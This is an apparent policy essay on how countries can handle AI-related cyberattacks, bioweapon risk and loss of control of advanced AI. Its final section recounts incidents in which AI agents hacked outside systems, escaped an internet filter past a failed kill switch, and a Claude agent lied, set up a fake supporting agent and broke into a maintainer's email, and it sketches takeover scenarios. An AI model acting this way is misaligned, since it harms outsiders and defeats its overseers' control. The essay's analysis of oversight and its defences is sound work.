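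Foreign defenders waited longer than the 18 days the order lasted. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, three months after the first partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA could not use (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). In October Anthropic included 5.1 in a larger programme for Glasswing members and other security professionals who qualify.

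The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But a foreign government could not safely rely on a court victory, because Congress could still pass the bill.

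### A defence that another country can withhold

No government can block every AI-assisted attack, but a country can withhold defensive tools made there. The hacker in Addis Ababa didn't need permission from the countries he attacked, whereas ENISA needed Anthropic's agreement to defend European systems with Mythos. While the export order was in force, ENISA also needed the US government's agreement.

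A country that bans all AI puts itself in ENISA's position by choice. When AI also helps defenders, a ban at home can raise the spillover (S in the earlier test), because attackers abroad can exploit flaws that the tool would have found. A government can avoid this with a narrower ban, such as one that keeps chatbots out of schools but lets security staff at banks and power companies use Mythos.

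Much of the protection also reaches countries that never use the tool. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, even in a country that has banned AI. Finding flaws in widely shared software is a best-shot problem, because one good search can protect users everywhere. Those searches do not cover software that only one bank or ministry uses, which is why the Indian payment firms wanted to run the model on their own systems.

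Withholding a model can also protect people in other countries. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public so that criminals could not use it, which benefited a hospital in Leeds even though the hospital had no access either. The order was harder to justify because it treated the hospital the same as Russian military intelligence. It probably did little direct damage, though, since defenders could still use Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.8, and models from other companies.

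Foreign politicians worried more about what the order could mean later. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that some had long feared an American "kill switch" for AI and now felt they had seen it used. Many called for European models and data centres. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a technology package that aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, but it had not settled who would pay. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would spread the cost, but each member would depend on the others to keep the service running.

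Chinese open-weight models are much cheaper to use. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the American order pushes other countries towards them. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the timing deliberate, but Z.ai cannot have trained the model in a day. Chinese models had been gaining users since late 2024, so the order did not start the trend, though it may have given customers another reason to switch.

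China may not be a more reliable supplier. In July 2026 it was reportedly planning to limit foreign access to its best models. Such limits could end future open releases. A country that already has a copy of an open-weight model would still be safer from a sudden shutdown than one that rents access from either superpower, but its copy would gradually fall behind the models that attackers use.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

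Uren thinks governments should worry less about who has the best model and more about ordinary security. Uren considers it hopeless to try to stop criminals from getting dangerous models, and thinks governments should prepare for everyone to have one. The security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just issued a joint call for organisations to get ready.

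Glasswing's early results give this view some support. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. A flaw remains dangerous until the software's developer writes a fix and users install it.

In an invented example, attackers will find 200 flaws this year in software that two countries use. One country has a tool like Mythos and finds 120 of them before the attackers do, but its hospitals and companies patch only a third of those in time. The other country has banned the tool and finds only 40, but patches them all.

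| | Country with the tool | Country without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers will find | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws that defenders find first | 120 | 40 |
| Flaws patched in time | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws still open to attack | 160 | 160 |

Both countries are equally exposed, so good patching can achieve as much as the tool. But the country without the tool cannot reduce its exposure further, because nobody can patch a flaw that no defender has found. If the country with the tool patched two-thirds of its flaws in time, only 120 would remain open. A country that patches badly therefore gains more at first from better patching than from the tool, until its patching is good.

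Slow patching has also become more dangerous because each patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI tested this on the browser Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before users receive them in an update. Z.ai's newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An expert could have done this without AI, but few attackers have the skill.

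A government can improve patching without permission from Washington or Beijing. It can set deadlines for hospitals, banks and power companies to install important updates and pay for the staff to do it. National rules work well even though the threat comes from abroad, because they reduce the country's exposure rather than change what the attackers do.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

An export control on a hacking tool is useful mainly until attackers can download an equally good one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares leading open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a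 Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company. Attackers may care about a model's price as well as its skill. One long run in the simulation cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's weaker V4-Pro.

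In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch used different tests from AISI, so the two estimates do not show that the gap has widened. A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would put an open-weight match for Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The match may take longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so by mid-2027 at the latest.

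These estimates weaken both the case for long export controls on a particular model and Uren's claim that restriction is pointless. Defenders can patch thousands of flaws in half a year if they have the restricted model and use the time. That time is largely wasted if the restriction also denies them the model, as the June order did to many of them.

Once an open-weight model catches up, defenders everywhere can download it too, so foreign governments can no longer withhold that level of ability. But a hospital may need months to approve and install a new tool that a criminal can use the same day. A country that had banned AI would also have to change its law before its defenders could use the model.

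### Compensation after an attack

A country that cannot keep attacks out might still get compensation for the damage. States have paid each other for cross-border harm before. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. A treaty makes the state that launches a satellite liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

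Canada knew whose satellite it was, but the victim of a cyberattack first has to establish who was responsible (attribution). Attackers usually work through other people's computers in several countries, and a state can hire criminals and deny any connection with them. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for private hackers only if it directed or controlled them. Even a government that is confident it knows the culprit may be unwilling to publish the intelligence that would prove it.

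OALABS could identify the hacker in Addis Ababa because he had edited his CV on a computer he used for the attacks. Even with his name and address, the 14 companies would have to sue in Ethiopia or get another country's judgment enforced there, and he probably could not pay for the damage.

Suing a foreign state is no easier. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed an unrelated case in which a man living in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware. Foreign states are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts. An exception covers some injuries in the United States, but the court held that it applies only when the entire wrong takes place there, and the spyware had come from abroad.

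Together, these obstacles can reduce compensation to a small fraction of the damage. Suppose an attack does $10 million of damage, victims can identify one attacker in five, half of those live where a court can reach them, and those within reach can pay a tenth of what they owe on average. The expected compensation is then 1% of the damage, or $100,000, which would neither repair the harm nor deter a hacker who expected to earn more. These figures are invented, but a victim would get little even if one of the three rates were several times higher.

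The AI's developer is easier to find than the hacker and has more money. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must put into national law a revised directive that treats AI systems as products and makes their developers liable for defects, even if they were not negligent. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not cover the losses of 14 companies. A victim would also have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The developer could reply that the hacker's requests looked like legitimate security work and that another model would have answered them too.

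Attackers who use closed models are somewhat easier to identify because the provider can keep records. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. As open-weight models improve, more attackers will be able to use them and avoid leaving such records.

A government could pay victims from a public fund without waiting to find the attacker, and finance it with a charge on AI providers that sell in its market. Victims would get money sooner, but most of the cost would fall on the country's own taxpayers and AI users. The fund would have to refuse or reduce payments to companies that had left known flaws unpatched, or it would reward them for neglecting security.

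## Biological weapons and downloadable models

AI models could give more people the knowledge to make a dangerous virus or other disease-causing organism. One of those people could then start an outbreak that spreads to every country, including those that ban AI. Unlike a cyberattack, which needs a network connection to reach victims abroad, a contagious disease travels with people, who may carry it for days without feeling ill.

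A national ban on downloadable models reduces only the risk from people inside the country. Suppose the worldwide chance of an outbreak from a biological weapon made with such a model's help is 1% a year (an invented figure), and each country's share of the risk matches its share of the world's population. New Zealand has about 0.06% of that population, so a ban that nobody there evaded would lower the worldwide chance from 1% to 0.9994%.

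### How much models help

The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that general-purpose models can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, but that how much this adds to the danger is very uncertain. Models do well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, for example, beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But a person with the right answer still has to obtain equipment and controlled materials and do difficult hands-on work. Some experts think these obstacles would still stop most beginners, while others think models already make the task somewhat easier than the internet alone does.

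Researchers try to settle the question with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The law and the danger of the subject limit what they can test, so they usually set harmless tasks that resemble the real ones. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no effect but had few participants, and that a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help.

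A larger trial had less alarming results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the beginners or helped them a lot. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the result is less reassuring now.

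Experts also disagree about whom the models help most. The number of people able to do harm stays small if the models mainly save time for trained biologists, but it could grow quickly if the models can replace training.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous in this way but could not rule it out.

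### Open-weight release cannot be reversed

A company can enforce such safeguards because it runs the model. It can filter requests and answers, and close a suspicious customer's account. None of this works on an open-weight model, because people run it on their own machines and can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Developers can leave hazardous data out of training, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many safeguards of this kind have had little thorough testing.

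Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. The American export order of June 2026 cut off Claude Fable 5 in one evening because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If the company had published the weights, the order could have stopped it from offering further downloads, but copies already downloaded would have kept working. A government that later found the model dangerous could make possession a crime at home, but it would have no way to find every copy there, let alone abroad.

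The same problem affects specialised AI tools that biologists use for tasks such as designing proteins. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

### The gap between open and closed models

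As with hacking, the gap between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long safeguards on the closed ones can keep a new ability from people who would misuse it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap at about three months. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, with the best closed models on the market.

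A common way to express an open model's lag in months is to find the earliest closed model that scored as well and count the time between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same company's scores, matched the open-weight GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found a gap of 3.4 months. The widest gap it recorded was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI, using its own index of many tests, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

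The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. None of these figures is specific to biology. They also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the most capable closed models is wider.

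Three months, or even ten, is little time to prepare for a pandemic. A government could buy masks in that time but could hardly build a vaccine factory.

### What open release offers

Open-weight models make AI much cheaper. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows them closely, describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a given task, although the newsletter's author still pays for closed models because they can do more. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and no foreign government can switch it off. Outside researchers can examine how the model works. Open biological tools also help scientists develop medicines, including in countries that could not afford a commercial licence.

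These benefits, like the risks, reach nearly every country. But many of the benefits come from models well below the frontier, so a government could welcome most open releases and still want a developer to test its most capable models for biological risk before publishing them. Benefits delayed by six months would keep most of their value, and nobody can undo a mistaken release.

The strongest objection is that one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. A country without such developers has even less influence. It can forbid its own firms to offer a model, but the decision to publish belongs to companies mostly in China and the United States and the governments that can regulate them.

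### Whether a border can keep an outbreak out

COVID-19 tested how well a country can shut out a disease. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March 2020, and from April it made returning residents spend two weeks in guarded isolation, mostly in hotels. These controls and a strict lockdown had eliminated the virus at home by June. About 50 people in New Zealand had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021.

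New Zealand reopened in stages between February and August 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated, and the virus spread widely. By the end of that year it had still recorded fewer than 2,500 deaths from the virus, while the United States had recorded about 1.1 million, or 3,300 per million people. At that rate, New Zealand, with 5.1 million people, would have had about 17,000 deaths, more than 14,000 above the number it recorded. Lockdowns and vaccination also saved lives, and the United States did worse than many other rich countries, so the border closure explains only part of this difference.

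The closure was expensive. Foreign visitors' spending fell from about NZ$17 billion to NZ$1.5 billion in the year to March 2021. Citizens abroad also had to enter what amounted to a lottery for isolation places. In 2022 the High Court ruled that this system had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to come home. The Treasury puts the cost of the government's whole pandemic response at about NZ$66 billion, but much of that went on support such as wage subsidies, which countries with more open borders also paid. New Zealand's economy shrank far less in 2020 than that of Britain, where the virus was spreading freely by March.

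After eliminating COVID-19, New Zealand kept it to a few small outbreaks for about 14 months. In August 2021 the more contagious Delta variant got in. Auckland spent over three months in lockdown, and in October the government gave up trying to eliminate the virus.

Taiwan also closed early and recorded about 850 deaths by the end of 2021, then more than 14,000 in 2022, many among older people who had not been fully vaccinated. Tonga had almost no cases until February 2022, when port workers tested positive after ships brought aid following a volcanic eruption. Britain is an island too, but it left its border largely open in early 2020. A team led by Louis du Plessis later traced its first wave to more than 1,000 separate introductions of the virus.

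A closed border delays an outbreak. New Zealand's delay saved many lives during Covid-19 because companies abroad developed vaccines in the meantime. New Zealand also had warning, because China first reported cases more than eleven weeks before the border closed. A disease that spread unnoticed for that long would already be inside the country. France or Thailand would find closure much harder than New Zealand did, because lorries and commuters cross their land borders every day.

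A deadlier disease could justify a stricter and longer closure. In 2020 Matt Boyd, Michael Baker and Nick Wilson argued in *Border closure for island nations?* that some natural and engineered pandemics would be bad enough to make closure worthwhile. In 1918 American Samoa's quarantine kept out the influenza pandemic that killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa, though American Samoa only had to stop ships.

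### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Making a pathogen takes physical material as well as knowledge. Laboratories routinely order custom synthetic DNA from companies, and those that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is linked to something dangerous. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers see synthesis as the main point at which to intercept misuse, because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical material. The same checks apply whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

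Screening is close to a weakest-link problem, in which the country that does least sets everyone's level of safety. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). A supplier that skips the checks can sell more cheaply and deliver faster. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. The scrutiny an order gets can therefore depend more on where the customer places it than on how risky it is (*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*).

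The count of suppliers probably overstates the problem. Some of the other suppliers may screen without saying so, and the large companies, which handle many of the orders, commonly screen. These include BGI and Tsingke in China, although China has no national screening rule. But screening also fails at companies that practise it. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material that should have raised an alarm, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the industry's screening consortium.

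A government can regulate either the suppliers on its territory or the buyers. In a hypothetical example, a country's laboratories place 100 orders a year. Of these, 50 go to domestic suppliers that do not screen them, 20 to foreign suppliers that do, and 30 to foreign suppliers that do not.

| Rule | Screened orders | Unscreened orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| Domestic suppliers must screen | 70 | 30 |
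| Laboratories may buy only from suppliers that screen | 100 | 0 |

The last row assumes that every buyer obeys, but someone planning an attack could still order from a foreign supplier that does not screen. The rule on buyers stops that order only if the supplier starts screening all its customers to keep the honest ones. Its effect on the most dangerous buyers therefore depends on how much business the country can withhold. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. A country with 1% of purchases could hardly expect foreign suppliers to change anything.

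### The rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the United States adopted a rule on buyers. Researchers with federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it in a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. The rule takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use software that a federal standards institute has tested to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A laboratory that breaks the rule can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

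As that title indicates, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, also notes that a later administration could revise the policy. Two biosecurity researchers quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) raised further problems. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the standards institute would get enough money for the work.

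Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. One of them, by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would bind every company that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills have unusual support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial interest, since many already pay for screening and a law would make cheaper competitors pay for it too. AI companies may also prefer a check on DNA to stricter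 limits on their models.

| Place | Rule | Who must comply | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buy only from certified suppliers | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Adopted, in full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance on checking customers and orders | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

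The British guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update the information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, possibly by adding screening to existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). New Zealand, whose border controls worked well against COVID-19, included a screening requirement in a bill that has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

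The EU also considered less demanding options. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares mandatory rules with voluntary guidance and with conditions on EU research funding and procurement. Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom work at RAND, say that cost-benefit studies of Britain and the EU found that doing nothing would cost substantially more than screening. Any such comparison depends heavily on how likely a deliberate outbreak is, which nobody knows.

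### What a country can do alone

A country can reduce the damage from an outbreak without anyone else's agreement, and most of the preparations also help against natural diseases. It can stockpile masks and medicines, improve ventilation in schools and hospitals, and plan how to close its border. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness for the same reason, and considers DNA screening only one of many tools.

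Vaccines matter most if a country can get them before its other defences fail. The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to cut that to 100 days for the next pandemic. An island that could hold out for 14 months, as New Zealand did, would then have time to vaccinate most of its people before the disease spread. AI may help scientists develop vaccines. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026), a team in Cambridge has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, meant to protect against whole families of viruses. A government that banned AI to prevent biological attacks might deprive its scientists of such tools.

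Few countries can develop and manufacture a vaccine alone. In 2021, countries with factories or early contracts got most of the first Covid-19 vaccine doses, while much of Africa waited. A small country can sign contracts before a pandemic, but a supplier's government may still block exports during one.

Disease surveillance also depends partly on other countries. A country can test its own sewage and hospital patients to learn that a disease has arrived, but to close its border in time, it needs another country to detect the outbreak and report it honestly.

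Screening and decisions about open-weight models both need international cooperation from the start. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the major open-weight developers, but screening has to reach hundreds of suppliers in many countries. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with basic checks and free or subsidised software, because suppliers in poorer countries may give up if they have to start with the best available system. A small country that cannot influence suppliers through its purchases could pay for some of that software, which might protect its people better than another domestic rule.

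## Loss of control of advanced AI

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against its developers' intent in ways that people cannot correct, perhaps because it hides what it is doing or has copied itself to computers the developers cannot reach. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, unlike an engineered pandemic, which requires someone who wants to start one.

The problem starts with training, because developers reward a model for results instead of writing its goals into it directly. They often do this by training it on people's ratings of its answers. The model learns to score well, which is not always the same as doing what its developers want. Paul Christiano, who developed the ratings method at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned of this in Toronto in November 2026, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. People also find it harder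 to grade a model's work once the model understands more than they do, which Hinton compared to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

A large-scale loss of control would affect even countries that had never used the system. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. Even an American president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which AI agents inside a company take control of it, copy themselves to outside computers, spread by the billions through the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. Even if New Zealand had banned every chatbot, its banks and hospitals would still depend on that infrastructure. Under the earlier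 test, nearly all of this harm is spillover (S).

### Escapes and break-ins in 2026

Developers briefly lost control of several AI systems in 2026. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had built a message board and worked together, apparently without OpenAI noticing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was closely monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. It later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

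On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had only limited access for a short time, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after cutting frontier training off from the internet. Later that month two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

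Other developers had similar problems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's environment. The most worrying behaviour occurred during tests of Anthropic's Claude by Britain's AI Security Institute. As Christiano described it in Toronto, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task and encountered the software's maintainer. It then lied, set up a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

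People found out and stopped the system in each of these incidents, so none was a full loss of control. Several resulted from configuration mistakes that engineers can fix. But the incidents show that an agent may attack outsiders to finish a task and that its developer may not notice at the time. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to use OpenAI's products.

### Estimates of the risk

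Christiano considers the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. On a podcast, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A yearly risk of 10% would amount to about 27% over three years. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

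Paul Christiano argued that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, so their abilities could grow much faster than safety methods. He told Patel (2026) in an interview that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, or AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, within a year. He also thought that no current safety method had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. He believes developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he accepts that few people agree.

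Anthropic judged the risk from its own models to be low as of July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, that the company is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The company had raised its rating from "very low" six months earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

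METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of frontier models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

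Christiano and METR therefore disagree less than they appear to. He was talking about systems that may exist in a year, and METR about those that existed in July. If today's models are safe because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve. METR again found the catastrophic risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

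Other researchers think the danger is small or distant for reasons that do not depend on any particular year's models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argue that dangerous flaws should show up early, because a company would not hand important decisions to a system that had failed at smaller ones. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since a brilliant system without money, legal authority or access to equipment cannot do much, and people can choose what access to give it.

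Their argument is convincing for hospitals and banks, which have good reason to move slowly. It is weaker for AI developers, which give new models access to their own code and computers long before anyone else uses the models. OpenAI's agents also took access that nobody had given them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that language models lack the understanding needed to plan in the real world and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month in 2026 make it harder to believe that these models are near their limits, though proving theorems is very different from running an army. And a system can get around people who obstruct its task without any wish to dominate them.

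Nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI from past cases, because there are none. Christiano's 10% is an informed judgement and could easily be several times too high or too low. Even 1% a year, a tenth of that estimate, would be far more risk than governments tolerate from a nuclear power station.

### A danger with few sources

Biological misuse could begin with anyone who can download a model, but a system able to escape human control would probably appear first at one of the few companies that train frontier models, almost all in the United States and China. Four of the American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of rogue agents inside developers.

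Suppose, using invented figures, that there are six such developers, four in one country and two in another, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 5.9%. If the first country's government cuts the chance at its four developers to 0.1% each, the combined chance falls to 2.4%. If the second government does the same, it falls to 0.6%. The first government could therefore remove more than half of the combined chance without a treaty, and an agreement between the two could remove about nine-tenths.

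The American government has shown that it can stop a model. Its export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening, and in August members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A home government can also inspect a laboratory, require it to report incidents and punish it for hiding them, but Denmark can do none of these things to a company in San Francisco.

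So far the companies have mostly supervised themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company admits that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors have in some countries. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, an evaluator, has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any power METR holds. A law could give evaluators powers that a company cannot take back. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield made a similar case in the Science Media Centre's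 *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, arguing that governments should set enforceable limits and that talk of slowing down misses the point.

The argument from few developers holds only for a limited time, however. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability could soon be available to anyone with enough computing power. Theft could spread it even faster. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He estimated that fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly a year. If one country slowed down after a theft, its rival could carry on with the stolen methods.

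### Countries without a frontier company

Countries with no frontier developer cannot give orders to one, but some control exports that developers need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could threaten to withhold these exports unless developers accept inspections.

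An embargo would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running for years. It would also invite retaliation, which the United States could carry out because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on it for weapons. This leverage is more useful for shaping an agreement that the large powers already partly want, since any system for tracking chips needs the help of the countries that make them. Most countries have no company that gives them this leverage.

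Far more countries can set conditions on access to their market. The code of practice that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed under the EU's AI Act lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers must assess and reduce. But the Act covers only models on the European market, and the model that got online in September was internal. To cover such models, Europe would have to make a company's right to sell any model depend on how it trains all of them. Like a process-based import rule, this would require checks at the source, so European officials would need access to American laboratories. A developer that believed it was months away from superintelligence might also decide to give up European customers for a while.

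Britain has done better by offering expertise the companies want. No British-owned company builds models that rival the best American ones, but American developers let the AI Security Institute test their models because it has enough skilled staff. The institute's work produced the evidence about Claude's fake supporter. Smaller countries could pool money and experts to do the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a proposal for regional safety institutes to help states that cannot afford their own. However, a company or its government can withdraw access at any time, as the EU's cybersecurity agency learned with Mythos. The paper also cites researchers who expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country.

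A government can also prepare for a system that has already escaped. It can require data centres on its territory to identify their customers and to shut down on request, which would deny a spreading system some of the computers it needs. Power and water companies can practise running without the internet. These steps would help against another incident like the one at Hugging Face, or a more serious one that took a few weeks to contain, but would do little against the kind of takeover Christiano describes. They are still worth taking because most of them also protect against ordinary hackers.

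### Treaties to limit training

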